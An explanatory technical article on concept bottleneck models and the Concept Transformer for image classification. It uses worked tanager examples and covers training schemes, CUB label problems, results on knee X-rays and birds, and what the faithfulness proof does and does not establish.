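# Concept bottlenecks and concept attention in image classifiers: how features are matched to human concepts, and how well the match holds

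## How an image classifier works and where concepts enter

A concept-based image classifier is a neural network that computes scores for concepts as part of assigning an image to a class. A *concept* is a property that people have a name for, such as "black wings", and that can be present in an image or absent from it. An ordinary bird classifier outputs only a class, such as "Scarlet Tanager", and its probability. A concept-based one also outputs high scores for "red body" and "black wings", and its designers claim that these scores produced the class. Whether they did depends on how the network computes the scores.

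Two North American songbirds make a convenient example. The male Scarlet Tanager has a red body and black wings; the male Summer Tanager is red all over. "Red body" sets both apart from most other birds and is useless for telling one from the other, while "black wings" settles which of the two it is. (Females of both species are yellowish, so nobody can read the value of "red body" off the species name alone. It belongs to the photograph.)

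Both species appear in CUB-200-2011 (Caltech-UCSD Birds), a dataset used in much of this research. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, about 59 per species, and a list of 312 attributes of the form "wing colour: black". Annotators judged the attributes for each photograph, making about 3.7 million judgements in total. A recorded judgement of this kind, by a person or a model, is a *concept label*.

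### From pixels to class probabilities

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a grid of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. Any one of these numbers is almost useless for identifying the bird in the picture. The part of the network called the *encoder* turns them into a much shorter list, the *embedding*, which makes the class easier to work out.

For most of the 2010s, the standard encoder was the convolutional network. Its basic part is a filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position, the filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the results. The sum is high where the image matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge, so the sums form a map of where the pattern occurs. Filters in the next layer slide over these maps, so numbers deeper in the network depend on larger regions of the photograph. At the end, the network averages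 each map into a single number. ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, produces 2,048 final maps of 7 by 7 positions for a photograph of this size, so its embedding has 2,048 numbers. Each number in the maps corresponds to a region of the image until the averaging discards location.

A linear layer then turns the embedding into class scores. For each class it multiplies every number in the embedding by a weight, adds the products, and adds a constant. The scores can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

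$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score of class *k* and $p_k$ its probability. All the probabilities are positive and they add up to 1.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one that is high for a red body and one that is high for black wings, and a photograph gives 0.9 and 0.8. The weights for Scarlet Tanager are 1 and 2, with a constant of 0, and those for Summer Tanager are 1 and −2, with a constant of 1. The scores are then 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5 for Scarlet and 0.9 − 1.6 + 1 = 0.3 for Summer, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. Changing the 0.8 to 0 makes the scores 0.9 and 1.9, and Summer Tanager then leads with a probability of 0.73. The redness doesn't affect the probabilities, because it adds the same amount to both scores and softmax depends only on the difference between them.

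The numbers in a real embedding don't come with such labels. Training adjusts the encoder and the linear layer until the correct class gets a high probability on the training images, but it doesn't push any one number to match a property that people would name. A single number may respond to red things, leaves and a certain beak angle.

### Similarity and attention

Many of the designs compare embeddings with each other. The simplest comparison is the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers position by position and adds up the products. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is 18 + 32 = 50, and for (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 12 − 12 = 0. The dot product grows with the size of the numbers as well as with the agreement between the lists, so researchers often divide it by the lengths of both lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result, cosine similarity,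 runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction. It is 1 for the first pair, since (6, 8) is (3, 4) doubled, and 0 for the second. Models trained on images together with text use cosine similarity to compare a photograph with a phrase.

Attention puts the dot product to work. It is the central operation of the transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. An element that gathers information has a list of numbers called a query. Every element it can gather from has two lists, a key and a value. The operation takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides it by the square root of the key's length in numbers, $d_k$, and applies softmax. The results are the *attention weights*. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked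 into the matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Take a query (1, 1, 1, 1) and three image patches, showing wing, body and sky.

| Patch | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Attention weight | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wing | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| Body | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
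| Sky | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |

The output is (0.67, 0.24), which is mostly the wing's value with some of the body's mixed in. Without the division, the weights would have been 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, much closer to all or nothing. The effect gets worse as the query and key lists get longer. If their entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, the length of each list. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push softmax into a region where training hardly moves the weights.

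Each attention weight is a patch's share of a total that always equals 1. Adding 10 to all three dot products leaves the weights unchanged, and if more sky replaces the wing patch, the weights still add up to 1. A high weight therefore means that a patch matches the query better than the other patches do, but it may still match poorly. This matters for the Concept Transformer, which uses attention weights between image patches and concepts as its concept scores. Such designs build on a hope already present in "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer and suggested that "self-attention could yield more interpretable models".

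### Vision transformers

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer to photographs with as few changes as they could. Their vision transformer cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A linear layer turns the pixels of each patch into an embedding, which has 768 numbers in the "Base" version of the model. The network adds a learned list of numbers to each embedding to encode the patch's position, because attention alone does not take order into account. It also puts an extra embedding that belongs to no patch, called the class token or CLS token, at the front of the sequence.

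The 197 embeddings then pass through 12 layers. In each layer, every embedding produces a query, a key and a value and gathers information from all the others, which is why the operation is called self-attention. This happens 12 times in parallel, in heads that work with 64 numbers each and can weight the patches differently. A small network then processes each embedding separately. The layer adds the results of both steps to the embedding, which therefore accumulates information from layer to layer. After the last layer, the network uses the CLS token's embedding to represent the whole image, and a single linear layer computes the class scores from it.

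A vision transformer can mix information from distant parts of an image in earlier layers than a convolutional network can. A convolutional filter covers a small window, so information spreads only over many layers, while self-attention can connect opposite corners in the first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues checked whether trained models do this by using the attention weights to compute the average distance over which each head gathers information. Some heads spanned most of the image already in the lowest layers, others stayed local, and the distance grew with depth. By the top of the network, the embedding at the position of the wing patch is therefore a blend that may hold a good deal of information about the body, the branch and the sky. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, point out that this breaks the direct link between a unit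 in the network and a place in the image, on which nearly all methods for finding concepts in parts of an image had relied. Anyone who highlights a patch and labels it "black wings" needs a further argument that the score came from the wing.

Vision transformers also need a lot of data. When trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, they scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. When trained on 14 million to 300 million images, they matched or beat those networks, and the best reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet. CUB has fewer than 12,000 photographs, so people who build bird classifiers, including concept-based ones, usually start from an encoder that someone else has trained on a large collection. Their classifiers inherit whatever mixture of features that encoder has learned.

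### Mutual information

Some of the disputes about concept scores turn on how much a score gives away, and mutual information is the usual measure. It is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A fair coin toss carries one bit of uncertainty. If a friend watches the toss and always reports it correctly, the report removes all of that uncertainty, and the mutual information between report and toss is one bit. If the friend reports on a different coin, it is zero. A friend who gets it wrong one time in ten is somewhere between, at about 0.53 bits. In symbols,

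$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about *X* beforehand and $H(X \mid Y)$ the average uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known.

Suppose a set of photographs shows male tanagers, half of them Scarlet and half Summer. Whether the wings are black gives one bit of information about the species, but whether the body is red gives none, because all the birds have red bodies. If a network's score for "red body" still lets someone guess the species better than chance, the score contains information beyond whether the body is red.

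### Concepts found afterwards and concepts built in

Recognising objects by named properties predates deep learning. In 2009, Lampert and colleagues used human-defined attributes as an intermediate step in recognising classes for which they had no training images. A system that has learned "red body" and "black wings" from other birds can recognise a Scarlet Tanager given only a description of the species. *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of concept-based classifiers (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), lists this work as related to current designs.

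Deep networks learn their own features without an attribute list, so researchers began to ask whether they form something like those attributes anyway. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) reviews the main ways to check. One of them, network dissection, finds the region of an image where a single convolutional filter responds most strongly and compares it with an outline a person has drawn around a concept, such as a bird's head. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, with both areas summed over the whole dataset. Later work found that a weighted combination of filters often matches a concept better than any single filter, which suggests that concepts are spread over many units.

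Researchers use a linear probe to look for a concept in a whole layer. Without changing the trained network, they collect its embeddings for images with and without black wings and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's weights define a direction in embedding space, which Kim and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2018, called a concept activation vector. Their test, TCAV, moves an image's embedding a small step in this direction and records whether the score of a class goes up. Applied to all images of Scarlet Tanagers, it gives the share whose Scarlet Tanager score rises when the embedding moves toward "black wings".

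The usual objection to probes is that researchers train them separately from the network, so a probe may succeed because embeddings happen to correlate with black wings, even if the network doesn't use that information. TCAV partly answers this objection by measuring how the concept's direction affects the class score. But if most black-winged birds among the examples sit in leafy trees, the direction will partly represent leaves, and its effect on the class score may come from them.

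Concepts can also be built into the model. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) distinguish post-hoc methods, which analyse a finished network, from explainable-by-design models, which represent concepts explicitly in an intermediate layer so that the predicted concepts influence the class. They also note that researchers use "concept" loosely, to mean properties that people define in advance, phrases from a text description, typical pieces of training images, or clusters that a network forms by itself. A cluster of green birds, for example, becomes a concept in the sense of a named property only when a person or program names it.

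The built-in approach took its present form in 2020 with the concept bottleneck model, whose final part is meant to receive information about the image only through a layer of concept scores. Knab and colleagues surveyed more than 100 works of this type, including two from 2020, eleven from 2023 and fifty from 2025. More than 80% deal only with images.

The survey separates the choice of which concepts a model should use from the choice of how the model connects them to patterns in its input, two decisions that earlier work tended to combine. Some designs start from a list of names and learn to detect each one, using labels from people or from another model. Others find patterns first and name them afterwards, in which case the name may not fit. With either approach, the score for a concept such as "black wings" may also carry information about other things, and it may not depend on the part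 of the photograph where the wings are. Designers also disagree about what happens when a person corrects a wrong score, and about whether useful information missing from the list of concepts should be allowed to bypass them.

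## Training a layer on human concept labels

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis by looking for a few named signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. An ordinary network trained on X-rays and grades may learn the same signs, but none of its internal values stands for "bone spur", so a radiologist who suspects that it mistook a smudge for a spur has no value to check. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) proposed a training method for cases where people have already named the concepts that matter. Developers collect labels for those concepts, train one layer of the network to predict them, and compute the class from that layer alone.

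The idea goes back to attribute-based systems like that of Lampert and colleagues. Networks that predicted classes directly from pixels soon overtook these systems, and named concepts got a reputation for reducing accuracy. Koh and colleagues argued that with modern encoders the loss in accuracy is small and the benefits are substantial. Every unit in the layer has labels, so anyone can measure how often it is right. The final predictor uses only the concept scores, so they are a complete record of its input. A user who spots a wrong score can also correct it and recompute the class, though a later section discusses how well that works.

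A model can predict a class from concepts that don't cause it. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany severe arthritis without causing it but can still be used to predict the arthritis grade.

### Two maps and three ways to train them

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) consists of two functions. The first, *g*, maps an image *x* to *k* concept scores. The second, *f*, maps the concept scores to a class:

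$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x))$$

The hats mark predictions; *c* and *y* without hats are the labels. The encoder and the concept layer together make up *g*, and *f* is the final predictor, often a single linear layer. To build such a model from an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to *k* units and add a loss for each concept. A loss measures how far a prediction is from its label, and the network is trained to make it small. The training images need both concept labels and class labels, but the trained model takes only an image as input.

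Write $L_Y$ for the loss on the class and $L_{C_j}$ for the loss on concept *j*, and let *i* run over the training images. *Independent* training fits the two maps separately:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_i \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *f* learns from the true concept labels, although in use it will receive predicted scores. *Sequential* training obtains *g* in the same way, then freezes it and trains *f* on its output:

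$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

*Joint* training fits both maps at once, with a weight λ on the concept losses:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

Most of the later designs in Knab and colleagues' survey use joint or sequential training, and far fewer use independent training alone.

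The tanager example shows how the schemes differ. Suppose the concept layer has two units, "red body" and "black wings", and the final predictor is linear. As in the earlier example, the weights are 1 and 2 for Scarlet Tanager and 1 and −2 for Summer Tanager, but the constant for Summer is now 2. A photograph of a Scarlet Tanager gets concept scores of 0.9 and 0.8. The class scores are then 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5 for Scarlet and 0.9 − 1.6 + 2 = 1.3 for Summer, so the probability of Scarlet is 0.77. Anyone can follow this step from concept scores to class and see that the "black wings" score determined the result.

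In a second photograph, the same bird sits in the shade, and "black wings" gets only 0.4. Scarlet now scores 1.7 and Summer 2.1, so the model picks the wrong species. A person can find the reason by looking at the concept scores.

With these weights the decision flips at a wing score of 0.5, which suits a predictor trained on labels of 0 and 1, as in independent training. But suppose the encoder's wing scores average about 0.5 for Scarlet Tanagers and 0.1 for Summer Tanagers. Sequential training would adapt the predictor to these scores. It might lower the constant for Summer to 1.2, which moves the flip to 0.3, and the shaded bird would then be classified as Scarlet by 1.7 to 1.3. Joint training changes the encoder as well. The class loss passes back through the final predictor and pushes the wing score up on Scarlet Tanagers and down on Summer Tanagers. The encoder can use any difference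 between the photographs to make this change, even one unrelated to wings, which is one way leakage can arise.

The weight λ sets how much the concept losses count relative to the class loss. For the first photograph, the class loss is the negative logarithm of 0.77, or 0.26, and the two concept losses are 0.11 and 0.22. With λ = 1, the total is 0.59, and more than half of it comes from the concept losses. With λ = 0.01, the total is 0.26, nearly all of it from the class loss. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes a standard network with a layer of *k* units. It approaches the sequential model as λ grows.

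Koh and colleagues looked for the weight on each concept's loss that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, and chose 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds. These weights differ less in effect than they appear to, because the loss is summed over 10 concepts for knees and 112 for birds. The total concept weight is therefore 10 for knees and 1.12 for birds, compared with 1 for the task loss. When Koh and colleagues tried 0.01 on the knees, the concept scores matched the signs they stood for so poorly that replacing them all with the radiologists' values made the predicted grade slightly less accurate.

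### Knees and birds

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which follows patients who have knee arthritis or are at risk of it. Each of the 36,369 data points shows one knee at one visit. They come from 4,172 patients, and Koh and colleagues kept all of a patient's data in the same training, validation or test set, so that the model was not evaluated on knees it had been trained on. The model predicted the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, radiologists' standard measure of severity, which Koh and colleagues reduced to four levels (0 to 3). They dropped eight of the 18 recorded signs because each was absent from at least 95% of the training data. The other ten describe bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowing of the joint space at various places in the knee. The encoder was a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, and the final predictor was a small three-layer network.

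The bird experiments used the CUB dataset with 112 concepts, an Inception-v3 convolutional encoder, and a single linear layer as the final predictor. In the sequential and joint versions, this layer received the raw concept scores, before they were squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. Using the squeezed scores instead raised the joint model's class error from 0.199 to 0.224, perhaps because it made training harder.

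The results below are for held-out images. RMSE, the root mean square error, is a typical distance between prediction and label. Koh and colleagues first rescaled the knee concepts to a common spread. Class error is the share of birds assigned to the wrong species.

| Model | Knee grade, RMSE | Knee concepts, RMSE | Bird class error | Bird concept error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 0.240 | 0.034 |
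| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 0.175 | 0.093 (probe) |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | – | 0.162 | – |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not hurt performance, and the joint and sequential models did slightly better than the standard network. On the bird task, the joint model came within 2.4 percentage points of the standard network. Koh and colleagues call the bottleneck models comparable to standard ones on both tasks, but that overstates the performance of the sequential bird model, which was almost seven points behind.

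The multitask network in the last row predicts the concepts and the class separately from the same features. It was more accurate than every other model on the birds, so the concept labels themselves seem to help the encoder, and the loss of accuracy comes from forcing the class prediction through them. But the multitask network doesn't use its concept outputs to predict the class. Changing "black wings" from 0.8 to 0 would leave the predicted species the same, so the concept outputs can't explain the prediction.

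Why did the bottleneck help on the knees? One reason may be that it makes better use of limited data. The sequential model needed only about a quarter of the X-rays to match the standard network trained on all of them. Koh and colleagues also worked out a simple case in which the concepts are a noisy linear function of an input with *d* numbers, and the target is a noisy linear function of the *k* concepts. As the training set grows, the excess error (the part that noise doesn't make unavoidable) of an independent bottleneck, compared with that of ordinary linear regression, obeys

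$$\frac{\text{excess error, bottleneck}}{\text{excess error, standard}} \leq \frac{v_c + v_y \cdot k/d}{v_c + v_y}$$

with $v_c$ for the noise variance of the concepts and $v_y$ for that of the target. With 100 input numbers, 10 concepts, a noise variance of 1 in the target and 0.1 in the concepts, the right-hand side is 0.2/1.1, or 0.18. A bottleneck therefore pays off most when the concepts are few and less noisy than the target. The calculation takes for granted that the target depends on the input only through the concepts.

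Knee X-rays come close to that ideal, because radiologists use these very signs to assign the grade. The labels also contain a peculiarity that probably helps. Apart from joint space narrowing, the readers recorded the signs only for participants who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit, and the dataset puts zeros for everybody else. A row of zeros therefore sometimes means that nobody looked for the signs because the knees were healthy, which is itself information about the grade. (This is also why Koh and colleagues merged the two lowest grades, which the signs could not have told apart.)

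### Could a probe have found the concepts anyway?

Koh and colleagues found that linear probes on a finished standard network predicted concepts less accurately than bottleneck models, which are trained on concept labels. On the knee data, they trained probes on the output of every block of the standard network, and the best had a concept RMSE of 0.68, against about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. On the bird data, the probe's concept error rate was 9.3%, against 3.1 to 3.4% for the bottleneck models. Most concepts are absent from most birds, so even a weak predictor can have a low error rate. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed concepts and false alarms, shows the gap more clearly, at 0.77 for the probe and 0.92 for the bottleneck. They also trained a probe on a self-explaining neural network, which learns interpretable features without concept labels, and it did no better on the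 knee data (0.676).

They concluded that developers who know which concepts practitioners use should train the network on them instead of hoping to recover them later. They would not have been satisfied with accurate probes either. A probe that detects "black wings" in an embedding doesn't show how to change the embedding so that only the wings change, so it is hard to check whether the predicted class depends on that concept. In a bottleneck, a researcher can check this by editing the one number that represents the concept.

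It is not surprising that a network predicts labels it was trained on better than a linear probe fitted to another network's features. On the birds, the probe also used only one layer, chosen to match the linear predictor of the bottleneck model. The standard networks may still have encoded the concepts in a form that a linear probe can't read, but linear probing, the easy way to extract them, gives markedly worse concept scores.

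### Birds on the wrong background

Training on concepts might also keep a network from relying on irrelevant features of the photographs. To test this, Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds. They cut each bird in CUB out of its photograph and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. They paired each species with a randomly chosen kind of scene for training, then reshuffled the pairings for the test. The Black-billed Cuckoo, for instance, appeared on forest paths in training and in coffee shops in the test.

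The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottleneck models and 49.6% for the sequential model. This is probably because the background predicts a bird's species much more reliably than it predicts a concept. Each of the 112 concepts belongs to at least ten species, so "black wings" appears in training against at least ten kinds of scene, and no single scene helps the network much in detecting it.

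Koh and colleagues call this a "toy experiment" and warn against generalising from it. The advantage depends on which concepts a model uses and what changes between training and test, and they don't expect an arbitrary concept set to make a model more robust. If all the black-winged species had appeared against water, the concept would have been tied to the background, just as the class was. The bottleneck models still misclassified nearly half of the birds. Their concept error rate was about 7%, twice the rate on the ordinary photographs.

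### One set of labels for each species

The bird concept labels in CUB came from crowdworkers, not bird experts, and only one of them judged each photograph. The annotators differed on details such as whether a belly was red or rufous. To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species: if more than half of the photographs of crows have the label "black wings", every photograph of a crow gets it. They then kept only the concepts that at least ten species had after the vote, which cut the original 312 attributes to 112.

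As a result, all photographs of a species have the same concept labels. If most of the Scarlet Tanagers photographed are males, a yellowish female is labeled as having a red body, and so is a bird with its body hidden behind leaves. Koh and colleagues note exceptions for hidden parts and for differences in sex and age, but consider the approximation mostly true for this dataset. The knee labels don't have this problem, since radiologists read each X-ray separately.

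Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured how well the species-level labels approximate the original judgements for each photograph. The two agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Agreement rose only to 84% when they discarded every judgement the annotator wasn't fully certain of, so uncertain judgements aren't the main cause of the mismatch. In roughly two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw a concept that the species label marks as absent.

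A model that reported exactly what the annotators saw in each photograph would agree with the species-level labels only 82% of the time, while one that recognised the species by any means and looked up its attributes would score 100%. To get the concept error down to 3%, a network has to predict attributes typical of the species even when the photograph doesn't show them. Koh and colleagues' concept accuracy on CUB is therefore weak evidence that their model detects black wings by looking at wings, and their comparison with probes on CUB has the same weakness. Their comparison on the knee X-rays is more reliable.

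The choice of labels greatly affects accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues trained joint models with a ResNet-18 encoder on species-level labels and on per-image labels. Task accuracy was 72.6% with species-level labels and 58.2% with per-image labels, and concept accuracy was 94.8% and 80.2%. Part of the drop may come from noise in individual judgements, which the majority vote behind the species-level labels removes along with real differences between birds of the same species.

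### Complete concept sets and the accuracy of recent models

A concept bottleneck can only match an unrestricted network if the concept set is complete. Knab and colleagues state the assumption formally: given the concepts, the class is independent of the image,

$$y \perp x \mid c$$

so that someone who knows the concept values would learn nothing more about the class by looking at the photograph. With "red body" and "black wings" on the list, this holds for male tanagers. Without "black wings", a Scarlet and a Summer Tanager have the same concept values, and no final predictor can tell them apart from true values alone. The model then either guesses or gets the missing information in by way of a score that is supposed to mean something else.

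On CUB, whether the concept set is complete depends on which labels are used. Each species has a unique pattern of species-level labels, so a lookup table could identify every species correctly. By contrast, when Saralajew and colleagues gave several kinds of classifier just the per-image labels, which record what annotators saw in each photograph, the best classifier identified the species correctly only 37.5% of the time. They don't treat this as a strict upper limit. The labels are noisy, and a yes or no omits gradations that a network could detect in the photograph. But the reported accuracy of bottleneck models is commonly 70% or more, which is too high for the visible concepts, as people recorded them, to explain alone.

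A CBM can lose much of its accuracy when concepts are missing. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) compared a CBM with a linear final predictor to an unrestricted network, which doesn't need the concepts, first with the full concept sets and then with many of the concepts removed. On AWA2, which has 50 classes of animals and 85 concepts, the CBM classified 97.6% of the images correctly with all the concepts but 74.2% with the reduced set, compared with 97.6% for the unrestricted network in the reduced-set test. On CUB, the CBM's accuracy fell from 68.6% with all 112 concepts to 54.6% with the reduced set, while the unrestricted network scored 81.7% and 81.3%.

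Even with the usual 112 concepts, the gap on CUB in this comparison is 13 percentage points, much wider than the 2.4 points that Koh and colleagues found for their joint model in 2020. The studies used different encoders and training settings, and Koh and colleagues had tuned λ for task accuracy, so the wider gap doesn't mean that the method has got worse. But developers can't count on near-parity on CUB. On AWA2, where the full concept set was enough for the task, the linear bottleneck did not visibly reduce accuracy.

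The encoder also seems to affect how close a CBM comes to the accuracy of a linear classifier. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on the same encoder, with concept values supplied by a model trained on images and text instead of by people. With a ResNet-50, the CBM scored 85.47% on a 100-class portion of ImageNet, against 91.30% for the linear classifier, and 35.44% against 47.33% on Places365, a scene dataset with 365 classes. The gap would have been wider if the CBM had not been trained to imitate the linear classifier. With a much stronger encoder and a different model supplying the concept values, the gap on the ImageNet portion was less than half a point, 96.14% against 96.56%.

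## The Concept Transformer, which uses attention weights as concept scores

A concept bottleneck model gives each photograph one score for a concept such as "black wings", but the score doesn't show which part of the photograph it came from. Attention weights between image patches and concepts might supply both a score and a location. Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022) built a classifier on this idea in *Attention-Based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*. Their Concept Transformer replaces the last part of a convolutional network or vision transformer, and developers can train the whole model together.

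Researchers had long used attention weights as explanations, usually by showing them in a heat map over the words of a text or the patches of an image, but by 2022 there was a good deal of evidence against this practice. Rigotti and colleagues argued that attention can still explain a decision if it runs over concepts that people recognise and no later step obscures how the weights affect the class. They claim that the resulting explanations are both *faithful* (they reflect how the model decided) and *plausible* (they convince a person). An explanation can have one property without the other. If a network recognises Scarlet Tanagers by the leaves around them but its heat map highlights the wings, the heat map is plausible but unfaithful.

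### From patches to class scores

The encoder produces an embedding for each image patch, and a linear layer turns each embedding into a query. The module also stores an embedding for each concept, which is learned during training and then stays the same for every image. Two more linear layers turn each concept embedding into a key and a value.

For patch *p* with query $q_p$ and concept *c* with key $k_c$, the attention weight is

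$$\alpha_{pc} = \frac{\exp\left(q_p \cdot k_c / \sqrt{d_m}\right)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\left(q_p \cdot k_{c'} / \sqrt{d_m}\right)}$$

where $d_m$ is the length of the query. The sum in the denominator runs over the concepts, so each patch divides a total of 1 among them. In the earlier example of attention, the patches competed for the weight of a single query. Here the concepts compete for the weight of each patch.

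The weights form a matrix *A* with a row for each patch and a column for each concept. For every patch, the module adds up the concepts' values, each multiplied by its weight, and a final matrix *O* turns the sum into class scores. The module then averages these class scores over all *P* patches. Everything after the softmax is linear, so averaging the weights first gives the same result:

$$s_i = \sum_c \gamma_c\,\beta_{ci}, \qquad \gamma_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \alpha_{pc}$$

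Here $s_i$ is the score of class *i*, and $\gamma_c$ is the relevance of concept *c*, its average weight over the patches. The coefficient $\beta_{ci}$ is how much one unit of relevance for concept *c* adds to the score of class *i*. It comes from the concept's value and the matrix *O*, so it doesn't depend on the image. This is the main difference from an ordinary vision transformer, where the values come from the image, so the same attention weight can have a different effect in each image. In the Concept Transformer, information about the image reaches the class scores only through the relevance scores, much as it passes through the concept layer of a bottleneck model.

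A photograph with just two patches and two concepts is enough to follow the calculation.

| | Red body | Black wings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights of patch 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Weights of patch 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Relevance | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Contribution to Scarlet Tanager | 1 | 3 |
| Contribution to Summer Tanager | 2 | 0 |

Scarlet scores 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 3 = 2.1 and Summer scores 0.45 × 2 = 0.9, so the probability of Scarlet is 0.77. If someone sets the relevance of "black wings" to zero and leaves the other relevance at 0.45, the scores become 0.45 and 0.9, and the probability of Scarlet falls to 0.39.

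The equations describe a single attention head, but the experiments use several, and the code that Rigotti and colleagues published averages the weights over the heads for display. Reconstructing the class score requires the weights of every head, because each head has its own contributions. Suppose "black wings" contributes 4 to Scarlet in one head and 0 in the other. Relevances of 0.9 and 0.1 then add 3.6 to Scarlet's score, while relevances of 0.1 and 0.9 add only 0.4, yet the displayed average is 0.5 in both cases.

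### How a concept embedding gets its name

The concept embeddings start out as random numbers. If training rewarded only correct classes, the module would learn some set of useful vectors, and there would be no reason to call any of them "black wings". Rigotti and colleagues therefore add an explanation loss:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\lVert A - H \rVert_F^2$$

$L_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary classification loss. *H* is a target matrix of the same shape as *A*, which the developers fill in using annotations that show which concepts appear in each patch. The second term sums the squared differences between the weights and their targets. If patch 1 shows only the red body and patch 2 only the black wings, the target rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the explanation loss in the example is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.10.

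This supervision links each vector to its named concept. The weight λ works as it does in joint training of a bottleneck model, and at λ = 0 the names are arbitrary. When a concept belongs to part of the image, annotators have to do more than they would for a bottleneck model, because they must also record where the part is. Later designs have kept the loss, including the one in *Concept-Centric Transformers* (Hong, Park and Pavlic, 2024).

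### What the faithfulness proof covers

Rigotti and colleagues support the claim of faithfulness with a short proof. Their Proposition 1 states that if a concept contributes more to one class than to any other, setting the concept's relevance to zero always lowers the probability of that class.

To see why, write the probability of the preferred class *i\** in terms of differences between scores:

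$$p_{i^*} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \neq i^*} e^{\,s_i - s_{i^*}}}$$

Each difference $s_i - s_{i^*}$ includes the term $\gamma_c(\beta_{ci} - \beta_{ci^*})$, which is negative because the relevance $\gamma_c$ is positive and $\beta_{ci^*}$ is the largest contribution. Setting the relevance to zero removes this term, so every exponential grows and the probability of class $i^*$ falls. In the example, "black wings" contributes most to Scarlet, and setting its relevance to zero lowers the probability of Scarlet from 0.77 to 0.39. "Red body" contributes most to Summer, and setting its relevance to zero lowers the probability of Summer from 0.23 to 0.16.

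The proof is correct, but it doesn't use attention. It works for any linear final predictor with positive concept scores, including the one in a bottleneck model whose scores lie between 0 and 1. It also doesn't use the target matrix *H*, so a Concept Transformer trained with λ = 0 still satisfies Proposition 1, although its concepts have no meaningful names. The guarantee therefore covers the step from relevance to class, but doesn't establish that the relevance of "black wings" has anything to do with wings. A vision transformer also mixes information from other patches into each patch embedding before the module receives it. A later section discusses how local these embeddings remain.

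Even for the step from relevance to class, the guarantee covers the direction of a concept's effect but not its size. Suppose "perching shape" has a relevance of 0.6 and contributes 2.0 to Scarlet and 2.1 to Summer, while "black wings" has a relevance of 0.2 and contributes 3 to Scarlet and 0 to Summer. The shape moves the gap between the two species by 0.06 and the wings move it by 0.6. A display that ranks concepts by relevance would put the shape first, even though the wings have ten times the effect on the gap. This is easy to fix by multiplying the relevances by the contributions, which are available in the model.

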